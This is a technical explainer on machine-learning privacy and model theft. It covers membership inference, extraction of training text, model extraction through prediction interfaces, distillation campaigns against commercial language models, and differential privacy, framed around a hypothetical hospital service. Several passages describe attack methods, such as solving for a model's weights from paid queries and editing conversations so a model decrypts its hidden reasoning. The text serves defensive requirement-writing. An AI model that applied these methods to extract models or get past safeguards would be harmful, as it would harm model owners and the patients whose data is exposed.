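| Attack | Balanced accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Members found at 0.1% false positives, CIFAR-10 | Balanced accuracy, CIFAR-100 | Members found at 0.1% false positives, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One loss threshold for all records | 59.4% | 0.0% | 78.0% | 0.0% |
| Attack on outliers only | 53.5% | 2.2% | 54.5% | 4.7% |
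| Likelihood ratio | 63.8% | 8.4% | 82.6% | 27.6% |

The single threshold gets its accuracy from recognising non-members, since a record with a very high loss was almost certainly not in the training data. Among the 1% of CIFAR-10 pictures with the lowest loss, which should be the most likely members, it was right only 48% of the time. A team that tested with this attack and looked at the true-positive rate would conclude that its model leaked nothing, even though the likelihood-ratio attack would find one member in 12.

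The reliability of an accusation also depends on how common members are among the people tested. If only one person in 100 on the attacker's list was in the training data, the attack with a 2% true-positive rate makes about 20 correct accusations and 99 wrong ones for every 100,000 people, so only about one in six is correct. An insurer that tests a whole town learns little, but the opposing side in a custody dispute, who already suspects that a particular person was a patient, may learn a lot. The true-positive and false-positive rates are suitable for a requirement because they do not depend on how common members are, and the group cannot know whom an attacker will test.

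### Recovering attributes and text

Membership is the least a model can reveal about a record. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) ranks attribute inference and data extraction as stronger attacks. In attribute inference, the attacker knows part of a record and recovers the rest, as with the rare marker. In data extraction, the attacker recovers whole training examples. Model inversion, as Carlini and colleagues use the term, recovers general features of a class, such as what a typical urgent scan looks like, rather than any single patient's scan.

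An attacker can correctly guess a person's attribute without any leak of training data. If smokers generally get higher risk scores, an attacker can guess from a high score that someone smokes, even if that person's record was not in the training data. To measure the leak, a tester can compare the attacker's success on models trained with and without the person's record. The drop in success when the record is left out is the training-data leakage.

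Extraction is easiest to study in language models, because a tester can recognise the text. The usual test is to take 100 tokens of known training text, give the model the first 50, and check whether it produces the other 50 exactly. A language model chooses each token with some probability, so Cooper and colleagues calculated the chance of an exact continuation by multiplying the 50 probabilities. Even if the model gave every correct token a 90% probability, the chance would be only 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5%. They counted a passage as extracted if the chance was at least 0.1%.

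To check whether luck could produce such chances, the study ran the same test on a novel published after the models were trained. Apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, no passage had a chance of even one in 10¹⁵.

They then moved this window a few characters at a time through 200 books, for 14 models with public weights. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles. The table shows what share of two of them, *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and the fantasy novel *Sandman Slim*, each of three models trained on Books3 would reproduce with at least the stated probability.

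| Model | *Harry Potter*, chance of 1% or more | *Harry Potter*, chance of 50% or more | *Sandman Slim*, chance of 1% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 43.26% | 0.38% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 4.40% | 0.27% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.10% or less | 0.34% |

Most of the models had memorised almost nothing of most of the books. On average, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 0.6% of passages in Books3, yet it reproduced nearly all of *Harry Potter* when given only the book's first few words. A developer could truthfully report the average without revealing that the model contained almost a whole book. Similarly, a hospital's assistant could have a low average and still reproduce one patient's letter.

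The test also understates how much an attacker with more of the text can extract. Llama 3.1 70B reproduced about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* when given 50 tokens of context, and nearly 80% when given 800. Commercial models have safeguards against reciting books, but *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) still extracted book text from four of them, ranging from a few per cent of a book to nearly all of it.

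### Membership tests that measured something else

By 2024, researchers had published more than ten new membership attacks on language models, many with high scores. They mostly used AUC, the chance that an attack gives a random member a higher score than a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. AUC has the same weakness as balanced accuracy, because it averages over error rates that no attacker would accept. These results also had a more basic fault.

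Few language-model developers publish their training data, so researchers had to guess which texts were in it. For the WikiMIA dataset, they treated Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members of the training data and articles from 2023 onwards as non-members. In *SoK*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) trained a simple classifier that counted words and did not use a language model. It separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.99, mainly by looking for years such as "2023". The attack published with WikiMIA reached an AUC of 0.74 on a model with 30 billion parameters, but nobody could tell whether it had detected memorisation or only the age of the articles.

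Meeus and an earlier team had built one of the faulty datasets. They had matched its books by date of first publication, but the word counter still reached 0.997 because Project Gutenberg had changed the standard text at the start and end of its e-books. When Meeus and colleagues used a random split of real training data instead, neither the original attacks nor five newer ones did significantly better than chance.

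*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses saved copies of the Pythia models from partway through training, with the text already processed as members and the text still to come as non-members. Developers shuffle the training text before training, so both sets are random samples of the same collection. Classifiers that had no access to the model scored between 0.490 and 0.505, as expected for a random split. Six published attacks on models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters scored between 0.487 and 0.513.

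All six attacks may understate how much language models leak, because they save compute by training no comparison models. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, ran the likelihood-ratio attack properly, with 128 comparison models for each attack. They trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters on random halves of a collection of up to 100 million texts. The attack clearly beat guessing, so the six simpler attacks had missed a real leak, though a modest one. With a normal amount of training text and a single pass through it, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699 depending on the model's size, and larger models did not consistently leak more.

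Training repeatedly on the same data raised the attack's AUC substantially. Hayes and colleagues trained one model once on a full dataset and another of the same size twice on half of it, so both processed the same amount of text. The AUC was 0.620 for the first model and 0.744 for the second. For a larger model, it rose from 0.573 to 0.797 over ten passes. The true-positive rate at very low false-positive rates did not rise with repetition and sometimes fell, so repetition mostly helped an attacker who can tolerate many false positives.

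Hayes and colleagues also looked at the 1,000 texts that the attack rated most likely to be members, and 713 of them were. None of the 713 was practical to extract, since even the most exposed would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of extracting it. A team that tests only for extraction can therefore miss a membership leak. Testing only for membership is less risky, because an attacker who can extract a unique record has also shown that it was in the training data.

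*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 attacks on models whose developers publish all their training data. Members and non-members were matched for quality, date and vocabulary where possible, and a word counter scored 0.50, which is chance level. The best attacks averaged 0.68. One of them, among the simplest, divides the model's loss on a text by the text's compressed file size, so that predictable text does not look memorised. It scored 0.59 on text from the first stage of training, close to the *CheckMIABench* result, and 0.78 on the smaller collections used in the middle stage. Shi and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of data, since curated mathematics problems were much easier to detect than anything else. When they deliberately mismatched members and non-members, scores moved by up to 0.42, more than the gap between guessing and the best attack.

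These results are less reassuring for the hospital's patients than for someone whose blog post went into a huge language model once. The scan model trains on perhaps 100,000 scans, including rare cases, and passes over them many times. It is also small enough for an attacker to train comparison models cheaply, whereas attacking a large language model would mean paying for 128 of them.

### Planting canaries

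Unlike an outside researcher, a developer can decide before training what goes into the data. The developer can therefore plant a canary, a unique, made-up record, and look for it after training.

Suppose the hospital group wants to train its assistant further on old referral letters. It writes 4,000 letters about invented patients, each with a random nine-digit code, and mixes 1,000 of them, chosen at random, into the training data. After training, a tester gives the model each letter up to the code and records the probability it assigns to the correct digits. All the codes came from the same random generator, so if the model assigns higher probabilities to the planted codes than to the others, it must have memorised them. A word counter could not tell the two groups of letters apart as well, so the test avoids the fault that spoiled WikiMIA.

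The group needs all 3,000 withheld letters, which have almost no downside because they never enter the training data. If the group fixes a threshold in advance and none of the 3,000 crosses it, it can be 95% sure that the false-positive rate is below 0.1%. With 300 letters, it could only claim a rate below 1%.

A canary in the letters is a random code, which is about as unusual as text can be, so a canary test may exaggerate the risk to a routine letter. It may also understate the risk to a paragraph that appears in 50 letters, unless the group plants some canaries 50 times. The group has to change its training process to use canaries, which Carlini and colleagues give as the reason that most audits rely on membership inference alone. Canaries would be a bigger problem for the scan model, because a planted scan with a random label teaches the model something false.

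### A leakage requirement for the hospital models

For the scan model, the group can use the likelihood-ratio attack on itself. It has all the training data and knows the training method exactly, so it can run a stronger attack than any customer could. With invented numbers, the requirement could be:

*An attacker has a patient's scans and their labels and wants to know whether the group trained its model on them. The attacker knows the training method and sees the model's exact score for each scan. Before each release, a tester shall train 64 models by that method, each on a random half of the 80,000 patients, and attack each model in turn, using the other 63 for comparison.*

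*At the threshold that wrongly accuses 0.1% of the patients left out, the attack shall correctly accuse at most 0.5% of the patients included. It shall not correctly accuse any one patient in more than four of the models trained on that patient's scans.*

The tester has to split the data by patient, not by scan. Otherwise, a model trained without one scan would often have trained on another scan of the same person, and the leak would look smaller than it is. A random split also prevents the WikiMIA mistake, which the group would repeat if it used last year's scans as non-members and a new scanner had arrived in the meantime.

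Each of the 64 models includes about 40,000 patients and leaves out another 40,000. The limit therefore allows 40 wrong accusations and 200 right ones for each model, whereas a model that leaked nothing would give 40 of each. At this limit, five in six accusations could be right if half the people on the attacker's list were members, and about one in 20 if one person in 100 were. The group may find the limit too lax, or may be unable to meet it, since the same attack found 8.4% of members on CIFAR-10. If the group couldn't meet it, it would have to consider differential privacy, which limits how well any membership attack can do, including attacks not yet invented.

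The limit on single patients exists because an average of 0.5% could come entirely from 400 people whom the attack finds in every model trained on their scans. Each patient's scans are used to train about 32 of the 64 models, which is enough to notice someone whom the attack finds repeatedly. The group could remove that patient's scans and repeat the test, since removing them also changes what the model learns from everyone else.

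Training 64 models on half the data takes about as much compute as training the real one 32 times. The test also measures the training method rather than the particular weights being sold. Hayes and colleagues found that the order in which a model processes its data can change which records an attacker identifies, so a pass for one set of weights would be weak evidence that the next set would pass.

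The risk score takes seconds to train, so the same test costs next to nothing there. It needs one more rule, which an engineer can check without attacking anything:

*Every yes-or-no field shall be positive for at least 50 training patients and negative for at least 50. The group shall merge or drop any field that is not.*

This would have removed the marker that only one patient had. A rare combination of common fields could still stand out, and the attack tests for such combinations.

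## How can a model be stolen, and what can a requirement against theft demand?

A customer can recover the whole model by changing each of the 20 fields in turn and comparing the two risk scores, the same method that exposes the patient with the rare condition. This is called model extraction, and it uses only requests that the customer has paid for. A model can also be stolen by copying the weight file, which is ordinary data theft. The group can demand that nobody copies the file, but not that nobody learns from the answers, because customers pay for them.

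### Copying the weight file

The weights are on the group's servers, and probably also in backups and on some engineers' machines. The usual protections for valuable files apply to all these copies: few people have permission to read them, a log records who did, and the disks are encrypted. However, the server has to decrypt the weights to compute with them, so an intruder who controls the server can read them from memory. Some processors reduce this risk by keeping memory encrypted and decrypting it only inside the chip, which makes computation somewhat slower and more expensive. This protection matters most when a model runs on somebody else's computer, for example if a clinic with a poor internet connection wanted its own copy of the scan model.

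Size helps the owner of a large model. GPT-3's 700 gigabytes would take more than 15 hours to leave over a line of 100 megabits per second, so a cap on outgoing traffic could stop the theft or reveal it. The risk score's 21 numbers fit on a sticky note. A requirement for the scan model might be:

*A tester with the account of an employee who does not work on the models shall spend five days trying to copy the weights from any machine the group owns, including backups. The tester shall not obtain them, and the logs shall show every attempt.*

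### Solving for the weights

The risk score is a weighted sum converted into a probability *p*, and anyone can reverse the conversion:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*₂₀*x*₂₀

The customer chooses the field values *x* and gets *p* from the service, so only the constant *b* and the 20 weights are unknown. Each answer gives one linear equation, and 21 equations determine the 21 unknowns as long as none of the equations follows from the others.

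The simplest choice is one baseline patient and 20 variants, each with a single field changed. Suppose the baseline patient scores 0.20 and the same patient ten years older scores 0.25. The left side of the equation rises from −1.386 to −1.099, so each year of age adds about 0.029. Nineteen more variants give the other weights, and the baseline score then gives the constant. If the group charges $2 a request, copying the model costs $42.

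This attack comes from Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*. They tested it on models of this kind trained on public datasets and needed 41 answers on average and 113 at most. The copies' probabilities matched the originals' to within a billionth. The number of answers needed depends only on the number of unknowns, so copying the hospital's model would cost $42 whether it was trained on records from a thousand patients or a million. The researchers also trained their own model on Amazon's commercial service and copied it in 70 seconds with 650 requests.

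Watching for odd requests would not help much. A baseline patient with 20 near-copies looks suspicious, but 21 real patients whose records differ enough would also work. A clinic could therefore have all the data it needs to copy the model after its first morning of ordinary use.

### Imitating a model that is too large to solve

A neural network's weights are harder to solve for because the equations are not linear, and a search for the solution can settle on a wrong one. Tramèr and colleagues copied a small network with 2,225 unknowns using 11,125 answers, five for each unknown, and the copy agreed with the original on 99.96% of test inputs. At that rate, copying GPT-3's 175 billion weights would take 875 billion requests, or about 800 years at three million a day.

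An attacker can sometimes still recover part of a large model. The last layer of a language model turns a list of *h* numbers into a score for every possible next token. Regardless of the number of tokens, the full lists of scores can contain only *h* independent patterns. An attacker who collects lists for more than *h* prompts can count the patterns to find *h*, then work out the layer up to a change of coordinates. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), a team that included Tramèr did this to two of OpenAI's smaller models for less than $20. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces. The attack does not recover the earlier layers, which do most of the model's computation.

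A rival can copy a model without its weights by training another to behave similarly. Training one model on another's answers is called distillation, and AI companies routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. To copy the hospital group's model, a rival with 20,000 unlabelled scans would send them to the service and train its own network on the flags, as if a radiologist had supplied them. A language model's answers are long texts, which the new model learns to predict token by token. The most valuable text is the reasoning that some models write before they answer, because it contains the steps as well as the result.

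### What AI companies reported in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI began raising concerns privately in 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, and opened an investigation with Microsoft, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of unfairly extracting results from US AI models*. In a February 2026 memo to a US House committee, OpenAI wrote that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had reached its models through third-party routers that hid where the requests came from. DeepSeek did not immediately reply to Seetharaman and Arámburo's questions for *OpenAI says China's DeepSeek trained its AI by distilling US models*.

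Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and does not sell them in China, has published the most numbers. In February, its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of holding over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accused seven. The summer figures below come from press accounts of the September report: The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) for Alibaba, The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* for Moonshot, and Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) for DeepSeek.

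| Company accused | When | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | reported February 2026 | over 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | reported February 2026 | over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | reported February 2026 | over 13 million |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July 2026 | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | over 12 million |

Alibaba's traffic came from more than 3,500 accounts, which Anthropic linked to one another because they all used the same fixed prompt to draw out Claude's reasoning. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half of MiniMax's traffic moved to it within 24 hours. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly passed their own customers' questions to Claude and kept the answers as training data. Some of those questions contained sensitive information, so the theft was also a privacy problem for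 people who had never dealt with Anthropic.

In September the NSA, CISA and FBI supported the accusations in an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns…* (2026), which named six companies and called distillation the core of their development strategy. OpenAI then accused Moonshot too, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models.

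China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, and noted that some American firms have disclosed distilling Chinese models. Moonshot declined to comment, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*. None of the three companies accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared.

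Large-scale copying almost certainly took place, since two companies and three agencies describe similar methods. It is less clear how much the copying helped, because the numbers count exchanges, which are weak evidence of how much a rival's model improved, and come from companies that compete with the accused. The advisory's dates are also unreliable. It says that by mid-2025 DeepSeek had distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among others, to train R1 and V3, but neither American model was public by then, and R1 had come out in January.

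The law on distillation is also unsettled. Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and others published a letter in July urging policymakers not to confuse ordinary distillation with unauthorised access to data. An intellectual-property specialist quoted in Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026) said that neither US nor Chinese law gives distillation a clear, usable definition. A hospital group that wants to forbid distillation should therefore define it in the customer contract.

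### What the defences cost, and who pays

The most obvious defence is to return less information. If the risk score gave whole percentages, the customer in the earlier example could conclude only that a year of age adds between 0.023 and 0.035, though more requests would narrow the range. Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding to four or five decimal places did nothing to stop their attack on a related kind of model. Rounding to two or three weakened the attack, but it still did far better than one that uses only the final label.

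Returning only a label makes a model take more requests to copy but doesn't prevent the theft. An attacker can adjust a record until the label flips, which locates the boundary between the two answers, and then recover the weights with an earlier method by Lowd and Meek. This took 2,050 requests on average, 50 times as many as solving the equations needed. A less exact method produced copies that agreed with the original on over 99% of inputs after 827 requests, or about 20 per unknown. At that rate, copying the hospital's score would take about 420 requests, or $840. Doctors who saw only the label, however, could no longer tell a patient at 11% from one at 19%. The group can measure how much protection the label adds by running the attacks itself, and how much doctors would lose by asking them what precision they use.

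Language-model companies limit what their models' output reveals by hiding the reasoning. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, suggests that Google probably stopped showing users Gemini's reasoning because it feared distillation. Anthropic returns Claude's reasoning in encrypted form, and developers send it back with the next message. Attackers could edit the earlier part of the conversation to get Claude to decrypt its reasoning and print it. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that, on the newest models, the service now rejects a request if the earlier part has changed. Honest developers also edit conversations, often to shorten them. They have to either rework their software or let the model continue without its earlier reasoning, which can use many more tokens.

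Limits on the number of requests per account are easy to test, but an attacker can get around them by using more accounts. Over ten days, Moonshot allegedly sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, an average of fewer than six a day per account. A limit low enough to catch those accounts would also block any clinic that sends ten scans a day.

Account checks look at who is asking and at patterns across accounts. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, Anthropic uses a two-stage classifier that wrongly blocks less than 0.1% of legitimate use, along with bans, usage caps and charges for blocked requests. If that rate applies to single requests, a service with a million honest requests a day might wrongly block up to 1,000. Anthropic also tightened verification for educational, security-research and start-up accounts,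 which burdens honest newcomers too. The company acknowledges that it has turned away significant revenue.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that the company's new methods cut the data harvested by around 90 to 99%. This estimate can include only the extraction that the company recognises. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) points out that distillers also buy logs of other people's conversations. These logs come from legitimate accounts that would pass any check. A tester can plant accounts and measure how many the checks catch, but can't measure how many real thieves go undetected.

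The three US agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers to suspected distillers, to make the harvested data less useful. A hospital group should not do this. If it suspected an honest clinic by mistake, patients there would get deliberately worse results and nobody would know. Suspending the account openly is safer. According to the advisory, distillers also run quality checks to detect such countermeasures, so the deception might not work.

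A watermark can help to prove a theft but does not stop one. The group could train the scan model to give fixed, randomly chosen yes-or-no answers to 50 secret images that look nothing like scans. An independent model would match about half of these answers and would have about a two-in-a-billion chance of matching 45 or more. The watermark would barely affect honest users because they never send such images. A copied weight file would carry the mark, although further training might weaken it. A model distilled from ordinary scans may never pick it up, so the group would have to distil its own model and test the result for the mark. The risk score cannot hold a watermark of this kind, because a weighted sum cannot give a strange answer to one record without changing its answers to others.

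### What a thief can do with a copy

A rival who resells the model costs the group money. An attacker who keeps the copy private may do more harm, because the group can't count requests made to the copy. The clinic that wants its scans flagged could use its own computer to search for a change that works, then send the service only the finished scan. Even an inaccurate copy can work. Tramèr and colleagues cite research in which substitutes that agreed with the target on only about 80% of inputs were enough to prepare altered inputs that also fooled the target.

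A copy of a model can also expose its training data. An earlier attack needed about 20,600 requests to reconstruct one recognisable face from a model that recognises 40 people, so reconstructing all 40 would have taken around 800,000. Tramèr and colleagues instead extracted a copy of the model with 41,216 requests, then reconstructed all 40 faces from the copy offline. Some kinds of model store training examples among their weights, so anyone who copies the model gets those examples too.

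Anthropic argues that a distilled copy of a language model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, such as refusing to help with cyberattacks, even though it gains some of the original's ability. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this claim, but it is plausible because someone distilling a model chooses which answers to train on and has little reason to include refusals.

### A theft requirement for the hospital service

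For the scan model, a useful requirement sets a price. With invented numbers:

*A rival has one paid account, has read only the public documentation, and owns 20,000 unlabelled scans. It wants a model that it can sell in place of the group's. A tester shall play the rival for 90 days with $40,000 to spend on requests, and may send any image and train any model on the answers. When both models are set to flag ten of every 100 non-urgent scans by mistake, the copy shall catch at least ten fewer of every 100 urgent scans than the original.*

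*A second tester shall spend the same sum through 20 accounts opened under different names. The group shall link at least 15 of them before the money runs out, without interrupting any honest clinic's service for more than an hour.*

The first part compares how well the models find urgent scans, because measuring only how often they agree would be misleading. If one scan in ten were urgent, a copy that never flagged anything would agree with an accurate original about 90% of the time. The second part includes honest clinics because the group could otherwise pass by suspending everyone who looked unusual.

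At $2 a request, the budget buys 20,000 answers. If a radiologist charged $5 to label a scan, the same labels would cost $100,000, so the rival saves $60,000 by using the service. To remove that saving, the group would have to charge at least as much as a radiologist, and then it would have few customers. It can limit what the rival gets to a label, for instance by returning the flag without the exact score. Even so, 20,000 flags may be enough to make a good copy, and the group should try distilling its own model before it promises the ten-point gap.

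For the risk score, no price worth the name is available, so the requirement should say what follows from that:

*The group shall assume that every customer knows the risk score's weights. No other requirement shall depend on keeping them secret.*

The customer contract can still forbid reselling the score, and legal action may protect against this better than any interface setting. But a contract does not restrain an insurer who wants to know whether a particular patient was in the training data, so the leakage test for the risk score should give its attacker all 21 numbers at the start.

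## What does privacy-preserving training guarantee, and at what cost?

An attack test on the risk score covers only the attacks the tester runs, even if the attacker gets all 21 numbers. Differential privacy limits every attack, even one by someone who has the weights. The hospital group would have to apply it during training, and the main drawback would be lower accuracy. The strength of the protection depends on two numbers, ε and δ, and on what the group counts as one person's data.

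### The promise

Near and Darais (2023), in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, a NIST draft that became final in March 2025, describe the promise informally. Whatever the result of an analysis, it would have been about as likely without any one person's data. Formally, a training method *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D*₁ and *D*₂ that differ in one person's data and any set *S* of possible results,

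Pr[*M*(*D*₁) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*M*(*D*₂) ∈ *S*] + δ

The probabilities come from randomness in the training method. A method that always produces the same model from the same data cannot meet the definition unless it ignores the data.

Suppose the group trains a model without a certain patient's scans, and there is a 1% chance that an insurer who studies the model will refuse her cover as a result. If the group includes her scans under ε = 1, that chance can rise to at most 2.7%, because e¹ ≈ 2.72. Under ε = 0.1, it can rise to at most 1.1%. Under ε = 8, the multiplier is 2,981, so the upper bound exceeds 100% and no longer limits the chance of refusal.

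The second number, δ, allows the guarantee to fail completely. Near and Darais point out that a method could pick one person at random from *n* people, publish that person's record, and still meet the definition if δ were above 1/*n*. With 80,000 patients, 1/*n* is 0.0000125, so the group needs a δ well below that.

The guarantee holds whatever people later do with the model, provided they don't go back to the data. A thief who copies the weights or distils the model learns no more about any patient than the inequality allows. Reusing the data weakens the guarantee. Ten analyses of the same records at ε = 0.1 each can expose a patient to a total privacy loss of up to ε = 1, so practitioners often call ε a privacy budget.

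Differential privacy does not stop anyone from inferring things about a patient from general patterns, such as guessing from a high risk score that the patient smokes. It also does not protect the stored scans from someone who steals the database.

### DP-SGD, step by step

The usual method for neural networks is DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent). It changes ordinary training in a few places:

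1. The algorithm picks a batch by giving each training example the same small chance *q* of joining.
2. It computes the gradient of the loss for each example separately. Ordinary training needs only the total for the batch.
3. It clips each gradient. If the gradient *g* is longer than a fixed limit *C*, the algorithm shrinks it to length *C*.
4. It adds up the clipped gradients, then adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ*C* to every number in the sum.
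5. It divides by a fixed number, the expected batch size *B*, and moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.
6. It updates the running total of ε and stops when the budget is gone.

In symbols, each step computes

θ ← θ − (η/*B*) · (Σᵢ *g*ᵢ · min(1, *C*/‖*g*ᵢ‖) + *N*(0, σ²*C*²))

where θ stands for the weights and η for the step size. Because of the clipping, no example can move the sum by more than *C*, so noise in proportion to *C* can hide any example, however unusual. The random batches help as well, since an outsider cannot tell which steps an example took part in.

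Step 6 took researchers some time to get right, because adding up the ε of thousands of steps gives an enormous total. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016) introduced a tighter proof method, the moments accountant, which gives a smaller ε for the same training and noise. With *q* = 1%, σ = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the moments accountant gives ε = 1.26 after a hundred passes through the data, while the strongest general theorem used before it gives 9.34. After four hundred passes, the values are 2.55 and 24.22.

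Implementation mistakes can invalidate the privacy proof. According to *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (May 2026), common implementations average over the batch in a way that gives weaker privacy than developers have reported. Near and Darais compare writing differential privacy code to writing one's own cryptography and recommend well-tested libraries. Google Research's *Differentially private machine learning at scale with JAX-Privacy* describes a library that handles clipping, noise, batch selection, privacy accounting and auditing.

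### From ε to a number that a tester can check

The definition gives a limit on membership inference almost immediately. Let *S* be the set of models that lead the attacker to answer "this patient was in the training data". If the patient was in the data, the probability of *S* is the attack's true-positive rate. If not, it is the false-positive rate. Therefore

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

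With a tiny δ and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, ε = 1 allows an attacker to identify at most 0.27% of the members of the training data. At ε = 8 the same bound is 298%, so it sets no limit. Applying the definition to the opposite answer, "not in the data", lowers the ceiling only to 99.97%.

This reading is too pessimistic for DP-SGD. As Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, explain, one pair of ε and δ is a single point on a curve, and DP-SGD satisfies a whole curve of such pairs at once. They recommend summarising the curve with one number, μ. An attack on a model with guarantee μ can do no better than someone who sees one random number and has to say whether it came from a normal distribution centred on 0 or on μ, each with standard deviation 1. That gives

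true-positive rate ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(false-positive rate) + μ)

with Φ, as before, the cumulative normal curve. The table uses their conversion from ε to μ at δ = 10⁻⁵ and shows the largest share of members that any attack could find at 0.1% false positives.

| ε | Limit from ε and δ alone | μ | Limit from μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 0.27 | 0.24% |
| 2 | 0.74% | 0.50 | 0.48% |
| 4 | 5.5% | 0.92 | 1.5% |
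| 8 | 99.97% | 1.67 | 7.8% |

The conversion assumes that the method's curve has the Gaussian shape. DP-SGD's curve usually comes very close, but the group should use its accounting software to compute μ for the actual training run. The computation takes seconds.

Even the tighter limit at ε = 8 is weak. It means no attack can find more than 7.8% of members, but the likelihood-ratio attack found only 8.4% in image models with no defence. The limit does apply to every record, including the most exposed, whereas 8.4% was an average.

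### Why models trained at ε = 8 often resist attacks

Known attacks do badly against models trained at ε = 8. Lowy, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference*, attribute this to two worst-case assumptions in the definition of differential privacy. It assumes that the attacker knows every record except the one in question, and it requires the guarantee to hold for every possible dataset, including the hardest to protect.

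They then analysed a more ordinary attacker, who knows only a larger pool from which the group drew half the records at random. For some pools, a method with ε = 7.5 protected against this attacker as well as ε = 0.1 would. The attacker guesses membership correctly at most 52.5% of the time, whereas the theoretical limit for the worst-case attacker at ε = 7.5 is above 99.9%. The result applies to a simpler method that picks one answer from a list, not to DP-SGD on a neural network. Outliers are also easier to spot, so in their simulations this extra protection shrank as the data became more spread out, and the patient with the rare tumour would gain the least.

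*Stolen Memories* (2019) tested its attack on models trained at various values of ε and warned that a large ε may not provide a practical benefit. This warning is particularly relevant to the hospital group because a contractor who labelled the training scans knows nearly all of the records, which is close to what the definition of differential privacy assumes of an attacker.

### What an audit adds

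In an audit, a group attacks its own training method and uses the results to find a lower bound on ε. *UniAud* (2025) gives this bound as ln(TPR/FPR), where TPR and FPR are the attack's true-positive and false-positive rates, allowing for sampling error. For example, if an attack identifies 2% of members at a 0.1% false-positive rate, ε is at least ln 20 ≈ 3.0. If the group had claimed ε = 2, its code or its proof contains an error. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* treats such a result as evidence that the method violates its guarantee.

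A low audit result proves much less, because a better attack might raise it. Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) note in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* that earlier audits of DP-SGD came within 30% of the proven ε under a range of assumptions, some of them with an attacker who sees only the final model. Those audits plant the most revealing example they can, such as a mislabelled picture, so they reveal little about the risk to an ordinary patient. They do show that a better proof is unlikely to lower ε = 8 by much.

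Modi and colleagues also built a filter that drops suspicious examples during training. It leaves the proven ε unchanged, barely reduces accuracy, and lowers the audited ε to about zero on a broad set of published tests. Either the filtered method is more private than anyone can prove, or the published audits miss some of its leakage. Modi and colleagues acknowledge this and do not present the audited ε as a guarantee.

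Audits used to require training many models. Even if a tester trains 1,000 models with a planted record and 1,000 without it, and the attack never makes a mistake, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence only that the false-positive rate is below about 0.3%. The audit therefore cannot show an ε above roughly 5.8, however large the true ε is. Newer audits plant many records in a single training run. *Let's Ask Gauss* (Agrawal, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gets tighter results from one run by adding up the signal from each planted record instead of reducing it to a yes-or-no guess. *Sequentially Auditing Differential Privacy* (2025) describes a test that checks during training and can catch a violation before the first run ends. For a group that mainly wants to catch coding errors, this test is probably the best use of compute.

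### One person's data, or one record?

The definition compares datasets that differ in one person's data, but many programs implement it for datasets that differ in one record. If a patient has 40 scans, removing them all takes 40 steps, and each step can multiply the probabilities by e^ε. A guarantee of ε = 1 per scan may therefore be only ε = 40 for that patient, which is too weak to protect them.

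Near and Darais consider the unit of privacy, meaning what the guarantee protects, in many ways more important than ε. In their smart-meter example, a guarantee for each reading hides a single reading but not a household's pattern of electricity use. They recommend protecting each person by default. One way is to cap the number of records per person, though a higher cap requires more noise. Another, which suits the scan model, is to combine all of a patient's scans into one gradient before clipping it.

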